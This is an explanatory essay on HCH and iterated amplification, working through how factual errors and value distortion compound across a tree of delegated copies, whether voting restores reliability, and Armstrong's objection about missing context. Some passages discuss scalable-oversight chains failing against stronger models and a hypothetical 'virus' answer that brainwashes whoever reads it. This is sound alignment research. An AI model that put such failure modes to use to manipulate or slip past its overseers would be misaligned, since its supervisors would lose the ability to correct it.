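# How errors and distorted values build up when judgment is delegated through a tree of copies of one person (HCH)

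## Humans consulting copies of themselves, and what the tree is meant to preserve

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined procedure for answering questions. A person who receives a question may hand parts of it to copies of herself. Each copy works for a short time, may hand parts of her own question to further copies, reports an answer and then ceases to exist. The answers pass back up this tree of copies until the person at the top can answer the original question. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), published the definition in 2016. He offered it as a precise account of what someone would conclude if a question received far more thought than one person can give it, and several proposals for training powerful AI systems on human judgment have since used it as their theoretical model. Nobody has shown that the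 procedure preserves the person's judgment and values when the tree is deep and each copy has seen only a fragment of the question.

### How the tree answers a question

Christiano (2018) defines HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a repost of his essay of 29 January 2016, by imagining a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would have given if he could use the machine while he worked. The imitated Hugh therefore has a machine too, which contains another Hugh with another machine.

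Suppose Hannah is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. In HCH, she spends an hour on the decision and consults copies of herself. She asks one how likely the operation is to damage her sight, another how its cost compares with years of buying glasses, and a third how much she minds wearing glasses. Each of them asks three more copies. The first asks which complications surgeons report, how often they persist, and whether a strong prescription raises the risk. The second asks about the clinic's fee, time off work, and the price of lenses. The third asks whether glasses keep her from swimming, whether she dislikes how she looks in them, and why she gave up on contact lenses. These nine copies answer from memory or from a page of text, without consulting anyone else. The three copies above them combine the answers they receive, and Hannah uses the results to decide.

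This tree has a branching of three, because each copy who delegates asks three sub-questions, and a depth of two, because there are two levels below the root, the copy at the top. It has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 nodes, each with one question and one copy. With branching b and depth d, the number of nodes is 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1), which grows very fast. In a comment under Christiano's post, cousin_it proposed a tree with ten levels of people, each of whom has one day and ten queries. That tree would have 1,111,111,111 copies doing about three million years of work in total. A billion of the copies, or nine in ten, would be on the bottom level with no one to consult.

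Christiano guessed that such a tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", depending on the person, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. This is a fair worry about any tree of short-lived copies, since no copy keeps learning after its time ends.

What the tree is meant to preserve depends partly on the version of HCH. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, separates a weak version from a strong one. In weak HCH, a copy can only receive a question, ask sub-questions and return an answer. In strong HCH, the copies can also write to each other directly and share an external memory, so knowledge can accumulate outside any one person's head. Zhu compares the people in strong HCH to ants that keep a colony running. Zhu was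 unsure how the accumulation of knowledge would work in detail. Most readers use "HCH" for the weak version, but by Zhu's account Christiano came to use it for the strong one.

### Where the recursion stops

Under the same post, Richard Kennaway asked how the process ever ends. If Hannah deals with the surgery question by putting it to the machine, a perfect copy of Hannah will do the same, and the question will be passed on forever without anyone thinking about it. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that only some strategies fail this way. A copy should answer the question if she can, and if it is too complicated, she should break it up and send on only the pieces. She can also tell the next copies how finely the question has already been divided, and report back if she made no progress. Kennaway concluded that a copy must only ask questions that are "smaller" than her own in some strict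 ordering. But then, he objected, the machine gives the same answer that unaided Hugh would have reached, only faster. Defenders of the idea would mostly count that in its favor, since the unaided person might need a million years.

Whoever runs a real tree must limit its depth or its total budget. The copies at the limit cannot consult further copies, so they must give some answer even if the question is unsuited to an hour's unaided thought.

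*Implementing our considered judgment*, an earlier essay by Christiano, defines R(Q, J) as the answer a person gives to question Q when she can call on an answering function J as often as she likes. A copy on the last level has nothing to call, so her answers define a starting function J₀. One level up, the answers are J₁(Q) = R(Q, J₀), then J₂(Q) = R(Q, J₁), and so on up to the root. Unlimited HCH has no last level, and so no J₀. It requires a function J that satisfies J(Q) = R(Q, J) for every Q, so that another round of reflection would leave every answer unchanged. Christiano notes that at least one such function exists if J may answer at random. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

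"At least one" allows for many solutions, as cousin_it pointed out in the comments. If Hannah always forwards the surgery question unchanged and repeats whatever comes back, then a machine that always answers "yes" satisfies the definition, and so does one that always answers "no" or one that tosses a coin. These solutions are harmless, but cousin_it also imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano had described this in his earlier essay as a virus V, an answer to every question that leads the reader to answer her own question with V. He thought such an extreme case unlikely, because there are many questions he could answer directly and would not answer with a virus. He worried more about searches through huge numbers of candidate answers and about questions that depend on each other in a circle. If careful scrutiny could not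 catch the bad cases, he suggested allowing only sets of questions in which every chain of sub-questions ends. In the comments he conceded that without this condition, the person alone does not determine what HCH is. He would not count on a training method to find the good solution, so if a bad one exists, someone has to rule it out.

A tree with a last level avoids the ambiguity because J₀ determines J₁, J₁ determines J₂, and so on upward, apart from chance variation if the copies are not perfectly consistent. But the Hannah who only forwards her question now gets back whatever hasty answer the copy at the bottom gave.

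### Why anyone would want one

In practice, a model trained to imitate Hannah's short answers would take the place of her copies. Researchers can collect thousands of answers to narrow questions that each take a person an hour or less, but they can't collect thousands of conclusions that each take ten years of thought. If short judgments, suitably combined, could stand in for long ones, a developer could use answers from ordinary people to build a system with far better judgment than any person's.

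The usual training method alternates two steps, amplification and distillation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes it clearly. In amplification, a human answers a question with access to a model M, a procedure called Amp(M). In distillation, M is trained to imitate Amp(M). The two steps then repeat with the improved M. Suppose the first model imitates Hannah alone. Hannah with several copies of that model is then a tree of depth one, and the next model learns to give that tree's answers in a single step. Hannah with copies of the second model amounts to a tree of depth two. Each round adds a level, but each training example still takes an hour of Hannah's time.

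She does not have to supply even that for every question. In Christiano's early essay, the machine calls on the person with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise predicts what she would have said. He also noticed a problem. If the training questions are random strings, nearly all of them are gibberish, so a predictor could be right on 99.999 percent of them and wrong on every meaningful question. He proposed training on the sort of question that copies actually ask one another.

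Hubinger notes that if training went perfectly, the model would end at HCH itself. That would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time, so any actual system only approximates HCH. Christiano named some approximations. HCHᴾ is a prediction algorithm P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Max-HCHᴬ is the output a reinforcement learning algorithm A (one that learns by trial and reward) produces when maximizing the evaluation it gets from a human who can consult max-HCHᴬ. In a third variant, the predictions come from a market. All three are easier to build than a direct prediction of HCH, because a real person with an assistant can supply the training signal, whereas no one can produce an example of the infinite tree's answer. None can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market it is built on. Christiano's hunch was that max-HCHᴬ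 could match its learner and that the other two probably fall short.

Zhu warns that the recipe is not Christiano's whole plan. In the full plan, the stronger system also inspects how the new model reaches its answers and rewards or punishes it accordingly. The resulting fast model does not think like a tree of people. For the imitation-only version, though, Hubinger says that even if training fully succeeds, the system is aligned only if HCH is. He sees reason for hope because the limit consists entirely of humans, whose conduct the designers can control, but he grants that those humans might, by accident or on purpose, carry out a policy nobody would want.

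### How the top answer can go wrong

Hannah's tree might simply get a fact wrong. A copy on the bottom level misremembers how often patients suffer lasting dry eyes, the copy above her has no reason to doubt the figure, and the root takes a risk she has underestimated. Someone with time could check this kind of error against a source outside the tree, the medical record. The difficulty is the number of copies, since even a small error rate per copy may spoil a large tree.

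A copy can also misunderstand the question she is asked. Hannah wanted to know everything the operation would cost her, but the copy reported only the clinic's fee. In Zhu's commercial example, an operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of AI agents proposes more views as a sub-goal, and another group competently delivers them by counting each view three times, though every agent means well. A copy is especially likely to misjudge her part when she sees too little of the whole. Here too there is a standard for correcting the error, because the person who asked knows what she meant, but she can apply it only if she notices the misreading.

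The third failure, a change in what is being valued, is harder to see. Suppose every fact is right and every copy has understood her question. The copy on risk returns a percentage and the copy on cost returns a sum of money. The copy on glasses, who has an hour and wants to be useful, estimates what Hannah would pay each year to be rid of them. The three answers are easy to combine at the root, and the operation comes out ahead. If Hannah had thought it through herself, she would have lain awake over the small chance of losing her sight and decided that no saving made up for it. Her dread didn't fit in a short answer, so it was left out of the comparison, though nobody chose that trade-off. Value distortion is a gap, created by delegation itself, between the tree's recommendation and what the person would endorse after careful thought of her own.

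Zhu warns that if you delegate to a well-meaning assistant who delegates to another, and so on, the one a hundred layers down will by default have an "extremely distorted version of what you care about". Copies of Hannah start from a better position than hired assistants because they share her values, but that doesn't ensure that each copy brings all of those values to her fragment. Zhu reports that Christiano's reply is to aim for corrigibility, which he considers a sturdier property than faithful values. A corrigible assistant is cautious about whether it is helping and checks back when it is unsure what its overseer would approve of. Christiano's intuition is that corrigibility is simple enough to learn and tends to reinforce itself, because a cautious agent wants to become better at noticing its mistakes. He has no proof, and by Zhu's account he would be far more pessimistic about his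 whole programme if this intuition turned out to be wrong.

The reply is incomplete for a tree of people, because a copy in weak HCH cannot stop to ask what a question meant. She can only send back a request for clarification as her answer and leave the copy above to try again, which uses up part of the budget. And the copy who priced Hannah's dislike of glasses had no doubt to raise, because she thought she had done what she was asked.

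### A yardstick outside the tree

An answer can be called distorted only by comparison with something undistorted. Christiano presented HCH as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". If enlightened judgment is by definition whatever HCH returns, there is nothing to compare HCH's answers with. The tree that sends Hannah to the surgeon has then stated her enlightened judgment, and her sleepless nights are irrelevant.

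Christiano did not take it so strictly. He wrote that the specification had "plenty of problems", and in a slightly different text on Arbital, *Humans consulting HCH*, he called it "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors. His virus shows why self-consistency can't be the whole test. It satisfies J(Q) = R(Q, J), but everyone who looks at it, Christiano included, says it is a bad solution, so they must be judging it by some other standard. A tree could also preserve a person's judgment perfectly and still be useless. Christiano thought that a four-year-old who could consult her own considered judgment about political economy would do no better than her first reaction. He expected adults with a few days per question to do much better, because they know to ask how to approach a question and have time to digest the reply. He did not expect this of adults with only a few seconds, which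 matters for any scheme that relies on very short contributions.

Adam Shimi argues in *Epistemology of HCH* that we cannot check HCH against real cases of enlightened judgment, because there are none to observe. People do have intuitions about such judgment, for instance that it should draw on many perspectives and should not change unless new information arrives. Shimi proposes to treat these intuitions as the data and HCH as a simple theory that ought to fit the important ones. In one of his test cases, which he adapts from Joe Collman's argument about AI debate without vouching for it, a sufficiently altruistic person inside the tree might ignore the question she received and answer a more important one. She would be acting on her values but not answering the question, so fidelity to the person can conflict with fidelity to the request.

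Shimi also compares HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that identifies what someone truly wants with what she would want if she had all the facts, time to consider every option, and enough self-knowledge to catch her own biases. This specifies the property people care about but not how to build anything that has it. HCH instead describes a structure one could start to build, and a separate argument is needed to establish whether that structure has the property.

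Value distortion is defined relative to what the person would endorse after careful thought of her own. This standard is a modest form of extrapolated volition, and Hannah could almost apply it in practice. She could take a month to read, talk to people who have had the operation, and decide, then compare her decision with the tree's. Zhu concedes that a person might reach more or less arbitrary conclusions through reasoning whose every step she approves of, though he thinks that the more rational she is, the less room there is for this. The larger problem is that people want deep trees for questions that no one could settle even in a lifetime, so they can't make the comparison. Experimenters can get around this by using tasks with a known right answer, which reveal false facts and some misread requests but leave values largely untested.

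Christiano concluded in the 2016 essay that it is "unclear whether the system continues to reflect the human's judgment". He thought that a more guarded person would make the system less capable but more likely to serve her interests, and he left open whether a prudent person could have both. If Hannah accepts only what she can check for herself, she gets little more than her own first opinion, but if she trusts every answer, she can use thousands of copies without being able to notice when one of them has put a price on her eyesight.

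## How a small failure rate grows with the size of the tree, and when voting repairs it

Whether Hannah can safely trust thousands of copies depends on how much harm an occasional bad answer does. Christiano took up that question in October 2016, starting with this example. Suppose an agent makes a bad decision 1 percent of the time, and a stronger agent works by combining ten such decisions. If any bad decision ruins the result, the stronger agent fails about 10 percent of the time. *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, puts the figure at 9.6 percent, because the chance that all ten decisions are sound is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 percent.

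Christiano warned that a model trained to imitate a tree of its own copies would become less reliable with each round of delegation unless something counteracted the loss. After several rounds, its failure probability could approach 1 even if it began exponentially small. To prevent this, he wanted a method he called reliability amplification, which would turn an agent that usually works into one of similar ability that fails much less often.

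### One bad answer in 3,280

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A tree with a branching factor of three and seven levels below the root has 3,280 nodes. Suppose each copy has a failure rate ε of 0.1 percent, and one bad answer anywhere makes the root's answer bad. The probability that the root succeeds is then 0.999³²⁸⁰, or just under 4 percent, so the tree fails about 96 percent of the time.

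A tree can go from dependable to unreliable in only a few levels. With five levels below the root it fails about 31 percent of the time, and with six about two thirds of the time. As a rule of thumb, failure becomes routine once the number of nodes approaches 1/ε, which is 1,000 here. By the same calculation, a tree of 1.1 billion copies would need fewer than about one failure in ten billion answers to keep its overall failure rate below 10 percent, and no person is that reliable.

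Two of the assumptions are pessimistic. The copies get no second opinion, and no parent ever notices a wrong sub-answer. Relaxing either assumption changes the result a lot.

### Three copies and a vote

Engineers have long dealt with unreliable parts by running a computation three times and taking the majority result. The majority is wrong only if at least two runs fail. If the runs fail independently, each with probability ε, exactly two fail with probability 3ε²(1 − ε) and all three with probability ε³, which adds up to 3ε² − 2ε³. At ε = 0.1 percent, that is about three in a million.

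If three copies at every node of the illustrative tree receive the same sub-answers and vote under these ideal conditions, the tree fails about 1 percent of the time instead of 96 percent, but it needs 9,840 copies instead of 3,280. The failure rate falls further if each voter asks her own sub-questions and three more voters settle each one. A bad answer then gets through only if bad answers reach two of the three voters, and the root's failure rate stays near three in a million however deep the tree is. But seven levels of this design take about 16 million copies, and it stops working when ε rises above roughly 3 percent, because bad answers then arrive faster than the votes remove them.

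Christiano adapted the idea to questions that call for judgment. His procedure draws three copies, lets them talk, and has each propose an action. All three then mark every proposal they approve of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If all three copies are sound, the action will be sound. If two are bad, they outvote the third, but the probability of that is only on the order of ε².

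The hard case is one bad copy among three, which happens with a probability of about 3ε. If the two sound copies can't tell good proposals from bad, the choice is random and the bad proposal wins a third of the time. The failure rate is then ε, the same as for a single copy, so voting helps only if the sound copies recognize each other's good proposals better than chance would. If they let the bad proposal through one time in thirty, the failure rate falls to a tenth of ε. Christiano hoped that repeating the procedure would turn even a small advantage into a large one. He regarded a fall from ε to the order of ε² as the best case, reached only when two sound copies can always agree, and expected something closer to a reduction by a constant factor.

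### What a vote asks of the copies

A majority vote on a sum works because every correct run gives the same number, but Hannah's questions often have many good answers. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random among a hundred possible answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. If the copies with good answers can't agree on any one of them, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no vote can push the failure rate below 1 percent. For voting to help, the copies need to settle on the same good answer.

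Agreement is harder still when an answer takes several steps. Three copies of Hannah might each have a sensible plan for dividing up the surgery question, one by medical risk, one by stages of her life, and one by what she would regret. If they vote for the first step of one plan, they depend on the copy who made it for the remaining steps. The other two don't know the rest of the plan, so they can't take over if she makes a mistake. Christiano concluded that the copies must be able to build a shared version of the plan that any of them could continue. He allowed a weaker arrangement in which only pairs can do this, provided the third copy can arbitrate if the two later disagree.

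Voting also assumes that the copies are about equally able. A bad copy that can't force through a terrible answer can still tilt the choice between two sound proposals. Sound copies that are as skilled as the bad one can offset this by favoring the better proposal, but a much cleverer bad copy can favor mistakes too subtle for the others to see. Copies of one person are about equally able almost by definition, but a collection of trained models may not be.

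The last drawback is that a copy who has an hour and must also criticize two other proposals has less time for her own. Christiano did not know whether a scheme could make up for this.

He therefore asked what a whole cycle of delegation and voting has to achieve. Delegation makes the system more capable by an amount Δ′ and multiplies its failure rate by R′. Voting divides the failure rate by R and makes the system less capable by an amount Δ. He hoped to find procedures for which

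Δ′ / log(R′) > Δ / log(R).

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost through delegation, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability restored through voting. The logarithms are there because failure rates multiply from round to round, while capability adds in his simple model. Suppose a round of delegation adds 3 points of capability and makes failures ten times as common, and a round of voting removes 4 points and makes failures a hundred times rarer. Two rounds of delegation and one of voting then raise capability by 2 points and leave the failure rate unchanged. If voting removed 8 points instead, the same cycle would lower capability by 2 points.

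When voting cuts the failure rate from ε to about 3ε², the condition is nearly always met if ε starts small enough. Some fixed number of delegation rounds restores whatever capability the vote loses. If those rounds multiply the failure rate by 100, the full cycle still lowers it as long as ε starts below one in 300, because 100 × 3ε² is then smaller than ε. If voting only cuts the failure rate by a constant factor, a small ε is not enough, and that factor has to be larger than the one by which delegation raises the rate. Christiano called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing", and thought that without good reliability amplification, cascading failures might defeat any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

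### Errors the voters share

Both 3ε² and the 1 percent tree assume that copies err independently, meaning that a copy who goes wrong does so by chance. A reader objected to Christiano that combining three identical agents is useless, and he agreed. His scheme draws the three at random from a range of possible agents. If the draws never differ, voting triples the work without changing the result.

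A shared error is a mistake the copies make because they are the same person. If one failure in ten in the illustrative tree is shared, meaning that all three voters at a node make it together, the failure rate at each node is about one in 10,000. That is some 34 times the rate under ideal voting, and the tree fails about 28.5 percent of the time. Thirty voters at each node would lower this only to 28 percent, because adding voters removes only the errors that copies make independently.

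The copy who put a yearly price on Hannah's dislike of glasses made this sort of mistake. Two more copies given the same question may well answer with a sum of money too, and the vote would be unanimous. Voting protects Hannah's values only when one copy forgets something the other two remember.

Nuclear plant designers guard against shared failures by building protection systems whose channels measure different things, such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow, so that a blind spot in one channel is less likely to affect them all. CeSIA similarly recommends checking an AI system's answer with a different method, such as a separate algorithm or a fixed set of rules. Hannah could give her three copies different reading material or tell them to approach the question differently. How much this would reduce their shared errors is unknown.

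Voting can also make errors more likely. If a question is so misleading that each copy independently gets it wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong about 65 percent of the time, and a larger panel does worse. Christiano's definition excludes this case because it assumes that all but a small fraction ε of copies are sound on every question they could receive. He treated questions that nearly every copy gets wrong as a separate problem, security amplification, which CeSIA describes as making such inputs exponentially hard to find.

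### When a parent can catch a wrong sub-answer

The other harsh assumption was that every failure ruins the final answer. In practice, Hannah would often still reach a sound decision. If the copy who looked up lens prices is wrong by a third, the decision about surgery probably doesn't change. If another copy reports that the operation blinds half of all patients, the copy above her is likely to be suspicious and ask again.

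Let p be the chance that a wrong sub-answer spoils the answer of the copy who asked for it, and let q(d) be the chance that the copy at the top of a tree of depth d gives a bad answer. A copy with no one to consult fails only through her own mistakes, so q(0) = ε. A copy higher up, with b sub-questions, succeeds if she makes no mistake of her own and none of the b sub-answers spoils her work. Each sub-answer is wrong with probability q(d − 1) and does damage with probability p. If all these events are independent,

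q(d) = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − p·q(d − 1))ᵇ.

While the probabilities are small, this is close to q(d) = ε + bp·q(d − 1). Applying it level by level gives ε(1 + bp + (bp)² + … + (bp)ᵈ), where bp is the average number of errors that would pass up to the parent if every sub-question were answered wrongly. If bp is below 1, the terms shrink, and the sum never exceeds ε/(1 − bp), however deep the tree. If bp is above 1, each new level adds more than the last, and the failure rate climbs until the approximation breaks down. Similarly, an infection dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average.

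The table uses the exact formula to show how often the root gives a bad answer in a tree with a branching factor of three and ε = 1 percent.

| Spoiling chance p | bp | 1 level | 3 levels | 5 levels | 7 levels | Unlimited depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 7.3% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5% | 7.7% | 18% | 34% | 77% |

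At a spoiling chance of 0.2, the tree is almost as reliable at seven levels as at three, and Hannah could add as many levels as she liked without making it much less reliable. At 0.5, it fails a third of the time at seven levels, and its failure rate rises to more than three quarters as the tree gets deeper.

Above the threshold, making the copies more careful helps little. In the bottom row, each level multiplies the failure rate by about 1.5 while the rate is small, so if copies fail a tenth as often, the tree can be only five or six levels deeper before it fails as often as before. Even if ε were almost zero, a deep enough tree would fail about 76 percent of the time, because an error would start somewhere in it and spread. Below the threshold, reducing ε to a tenth reduces the failure rate to a tenth at every depth.

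The threshold gets stricter as the branching grows. A copy who asks three sub-questions can let at most a third of the wrong answers she receives make her own answer wrong. For a copy who asks ten, the limit is a tenth, and she has less time to check each answer. This matters for the ten-query trees that people imagine when they say HCH could rediscover centuries of science. The formula also leaves out blind spots that parent and child share. A copy is less likely to catch a mistake she would have made herself, so p is higher for the very errors that voting can't remove.

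Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, proved a closely related limit for long chains of reasoning. In their model a system applies the same step again and again. From a correct intermediate result, the next step goes wrong with probability ε. From an incorrect one, it lands back on the correct answer with probability at most c. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

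sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

As n grows, this bound approaches c/(c + ε). If ε is 1 percent, the system is right at most 9 percent of the time when c is 0.1 percent, and at most half the time when c is 1 percent. A chain is a tree with a branching factor of one, and the chain and tree calculations agree exactly in that case. If a child's wrong answer spoils its parent's answer with probability p, the parent recovers with probability (1 − p)(1 − ε). With this value for c, a p of 0.2 gives a failure rate of 1.2 percent by either formula.

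Dziri and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from their formula because they assume that a system recovers from errors only by luck. In a long multiplication, a wrong carry almost never leads back to the right digits, so c is far smaller than ε and success falls toward zero. They also prove a bound for many independent steps whose results a perfect final step combines. If no two sets of results lead to the same answer, this bound reduces to the sum that gave 96 percent for Hannah's tree. Neither proof is specific to language models. But a copy who notices that a sub-answer is absurd isn't relying on luck, so the pessimistic limit applies to HCH only to the extent that copies can't notice such errors.

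Their experiments suggest how errors spread when nothing checks them. They had GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 work through multiplications, logic puzzles and a small optimization problem, and compared the intermediate values with the correct ones. Errors carried over from an earlier step usually outnumbered new ones. The models date from 2023 and earlier, so their accuracy is a poor guide to current systems. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82.3 percent of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working. The researchers attribute these cases to memorized answers. Judging a tree only by its final answers can therefore miss faulty reasoning further down.

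### Training a model on a tree that makes mistakes

A model trained on the tree's answers, as in amplification and distillation, can repeat the tree's mistakes, add to them, or avoid some of them.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, ran the first experiments on this method, using five puzzles with known right answers. In one, the main model receives a permutation, a rule that rearranges up to 64 items, and must say where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. A short program played the human and chose the sub-questions. To find where an item goes after 2k steps, it asks where the item is after k steps and then where k more steps lead from there. A second model learned to imitate this program from between 6,000 and 24,000 examples, depending on the puzzle. The main model began by answering at random and learned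 from the answers that the imitator produced with the main model's help.

The main model learned all five tasks nearly as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers, which needed tens of millions of them. The paper plots accuracy separately for permutations that need different numbers of levels of splitting, and these curves show the errors building up. The model was always a little less accurate than the combined system it imitated. The combined system at one level was in turn slightly less accurate than the model at the level below, since it needed several correct answers from that model to produce one. In this puzzle a wrong sub-answer almost always makes the answer built on it wrong, because a permutation sends different items to different places. The tree is therefore above the threshold, with a branching of two and a spoiling chance close to 1. It still worked, probably because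 it had only five levels and the model's error rate on the easier levels was very low.

Some of the other puzzles had checks built in. To find the shortest route through a network, the overseer program requests the first stop on the way, then looks up whether that stop is next to the starting point. If it isn't, the program returns a question mark instead of a distance. To choose the first stop, it compares two candidates, discards any that fail the same test, and, if both pass, requests a judgment of which is nearer to the destination. These checks take little extra work and lower p because one fact settles each of them, but Hannah can't look up whether her fear of blindness has received enough weight.

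Christiano and colleagues acknowledged how limited their setup was. It does not test whether people can divide real questions usefully, because a program did all the dividing and they chose tasks whose answers a computer can check. Those tasks, such as the ones on permutations, also involve no preferences, so the experiments cannot show whether the tree distorts values.

In the same year, Jan Leike and colleagues listed error accumulation as an open question for recursive reward modeling, a related method in which AI assistants help a person judge the work of the next, more capable assistant. They asked whether one assistant's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next, or whether designers could reduce them, for instance by using groups of assistants or training some to look for errors. If the errors stayed bounded, they thought, one could argue by induction that the whole series is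 aligned, showing that each step preserves alignment.

Richard Möhn, an independent researcher whom Christiano funded and advised, wanted to measure how failures in the overseer affect the trained model. He adapted the 2018 code and ran it with a tiny model on easy tasks. He called one result encouraging: the model became more reliable than its overseer, whereas in the 2018 paper it was less reliable. He said the small scale yielded few insights, and that his other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his own mistakes. He planned to repeat the work with reinforcement learning, but left the field in 2020 with the project at an early stage.

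His result is plausible because training can act like a vote. If the overseer answers a question correctly nine times in ten and errs at random otherwise, a model that learns the most common answer will be right every time. A model trained by reward rather than imitation gets some of the same benefit. Christiano pointed out that an overseer who fails 1 percent of the time shifts the average reward by only about 0.01, which should be too little to make a very bad action look attractive.

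This protection, like a vote's, works against random errors but not shared ones. The research group EleutherAI, discussing strong models trained by weaker supervisors, notes that the model would ideally learn the intended task and ignore the flaws in its training data, but that it could in principle predict the data better by also learning the supervisor's inaccuracies. It can't learn random slips, because they are unpredictable. But if Hannah's copies always translate dread into money, the habit is predictable, and a good imitator will acquire it. The next round then builds its tree from thousands of copies that all have the habit. A critic of Christiano's scheme made this point, arguing that reliability amplification removes visible errors, but distillation spreads to every copy the errors that are too well hidden for a sound copy to spot.

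*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the fullest later attempt at Leike's question, is a theoretical analysis of a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. According to a summary by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, a weak overseer faces a much stronger opponent if there are too few levels, and the chance of failure at each step compounds if there are too many. For a total gap of 400 points in Elo rating, at which the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven, the best number of levels gave a success rate of 51.7 percent in a debate game and 13.5 percent in Mafia, a game of hidden identities. Larger gaps gave lower rates.

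These figures are calculated from a model fitted to the games, and nobody ran the chains themselves. They also concern opponents who try to win, whereas Hannah's copies are on her side and no cleverer than she is. They apply more closely to the training process, in which each new model is supposed to be more capable than the one that helped train it. Adding levels there narrows the gap at each step, but the risk of failure compounds across the levels, as it did in the tree of 3,280 copies.

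## Armstrong's objection that a copy without the full context misjudges its task

Calculations of failure rates classify each copy's answer as good or bad and estimate how often it is bad. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that anyone can sort answers this way. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), he argued that whether an action is good depends on facts that the agent carrying it out usually can't see. If he is right, the failure rate ε depends on the kind of fragment Hannah is given as well as on Hannah herself. She might almost never fail on one kind and fail most of the time on another, even if she is equally careful with both.

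### Aligned for which tasks

Armstrong objected to amplification's assumption that a human working with aligned assistants forms an aligned system. He had no real objection to distillation, whose success he regarded as an empirical matter.

Armstrong thought "aligned" always carries an unstated condition. A spam filter, for example, serves people as long as it can't influence who sends and receives messages. Even people are only conditionally aligned with themselves, since circumstances can lead them to act against their own interests. His one exception was a hypothetical "friendly AI", which would serve people in almost any situation and at any level of power, but which nobody knows how to build.

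Armstrong wrote T[n] for the tasks that the nth model attempts and P[n] for the policies it can choose among, a rough measure of its power. "Preserving alignment" could then mean that if model n is aligned on T[n] with P[n], so is model n + 1. He agreed that some process could probably achieve this. But model n + 1 will attempt bigger tasks with more policies to choose from, so it has to be aligned on T[n+1] with P[n+1], which is a different and much harder requirement.

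The weaker claim can't support a proof by induction. If the first model is aligned on its own tasks, it follows only that the second model is aligned on the first model's tasks, but the next step requires the second model to be aligned on its own tasks. Leike and colleagues hoped to argue by induction that a whole series of assistants is aligned, and they would have to fill this gap. In an ideal tree every copy is Hannah, so no copy is more powerful than another, but the tasks still change from level to level.

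### The pigeon in the road

Few acts are wrong in every situation. Armstrong notes that kidnapping may be right if the person is an escaped prisoner, that surgeons cut people, and that films manipulate emotions. He then imagines an agent that has to drive a virtuous person to an important meeting and finds a pigeon in the road. If it is a common pigeon in a city that has too many of them, the driver may reasonably keep going. If it is the last male passenger pigeon, the driver should stop, even if that delays the meeting. The instruction is the same in both cases, so the driver can't tell from it which case applies.

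An agent can't know that it is acting well unless it knows the trade-offs and risks around its task. Armstrong saw two ways to deal with this. The delegator can pass on the entire context, but the scheme was meant to make each assistant safe in its own role, with only the agent at the top needing the overall picture. Or the delegator can specify in advance how to settle every trade-off that might come up. Armstrong thought that for anything complicated, this is as hard as building a friendly AI.

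Hannah's copies are better placed than the driver because they know everything Hannah knew when the process began. But they don't know what the other copies have found out since, and often don't know why they are being asked the question. Suppose one copy has to work out which week Hannah could have surgery and miss the least work. She picks the week before a beach holiday, when the office is quiet anyway. In another branch, a copy has just read that patients should stay out of the water for a while after the operation. Both answers are correct, but the surgery will spoil the holiday unless a copy higher up happens to compare them. Having three copies vote on the date wouldn't help, because they would all pick the same week without having seen the other branch.

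Armstrong's choice between the entire context and a complete specification is too stark, because human drivers mostly manage with neither. They follow defaults such as braking when it is safe, notice when something looks odd, and phone to ask. A copy can also pass an open question up to someone who may know by answering conditionally, as in "The second week of June, unless there are restrictions afterwards". These habits depend on experience of what is normal, so they work for driving and eye surgery. But the large tasks Armstrong had in mind include ending death and carrying out long-term policies, where nobody has the experience to know which detail should make a copy stop and ask.

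### Summaries and unsettled preferences

The root gets the whole picture only secondhand. Armstrong compares her to a king whose all-seeing ministers summarize the facts for him and predict the results of each policy. They could lead him to any decision by their choice of words, and if they coordinated their lies, he would have no way to find out.

Copies of Hannah have little reason to conspire against her, but Armstrong's more serious worry is that true summaries could easily sway her even if no one meant to manipulate her. "One patient in a hundred has lasting trouble" and "ninety-nine patients in a hundred recover fully" report the same fact, yet Hannah may decide differently depending on which one she reads. Copies of one person share all her biases, and a bias shared by all the summarizers can determine her decision. Armstrong thought there might be no neutral wording, because every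 way of summarizing could change what the reader prefers.

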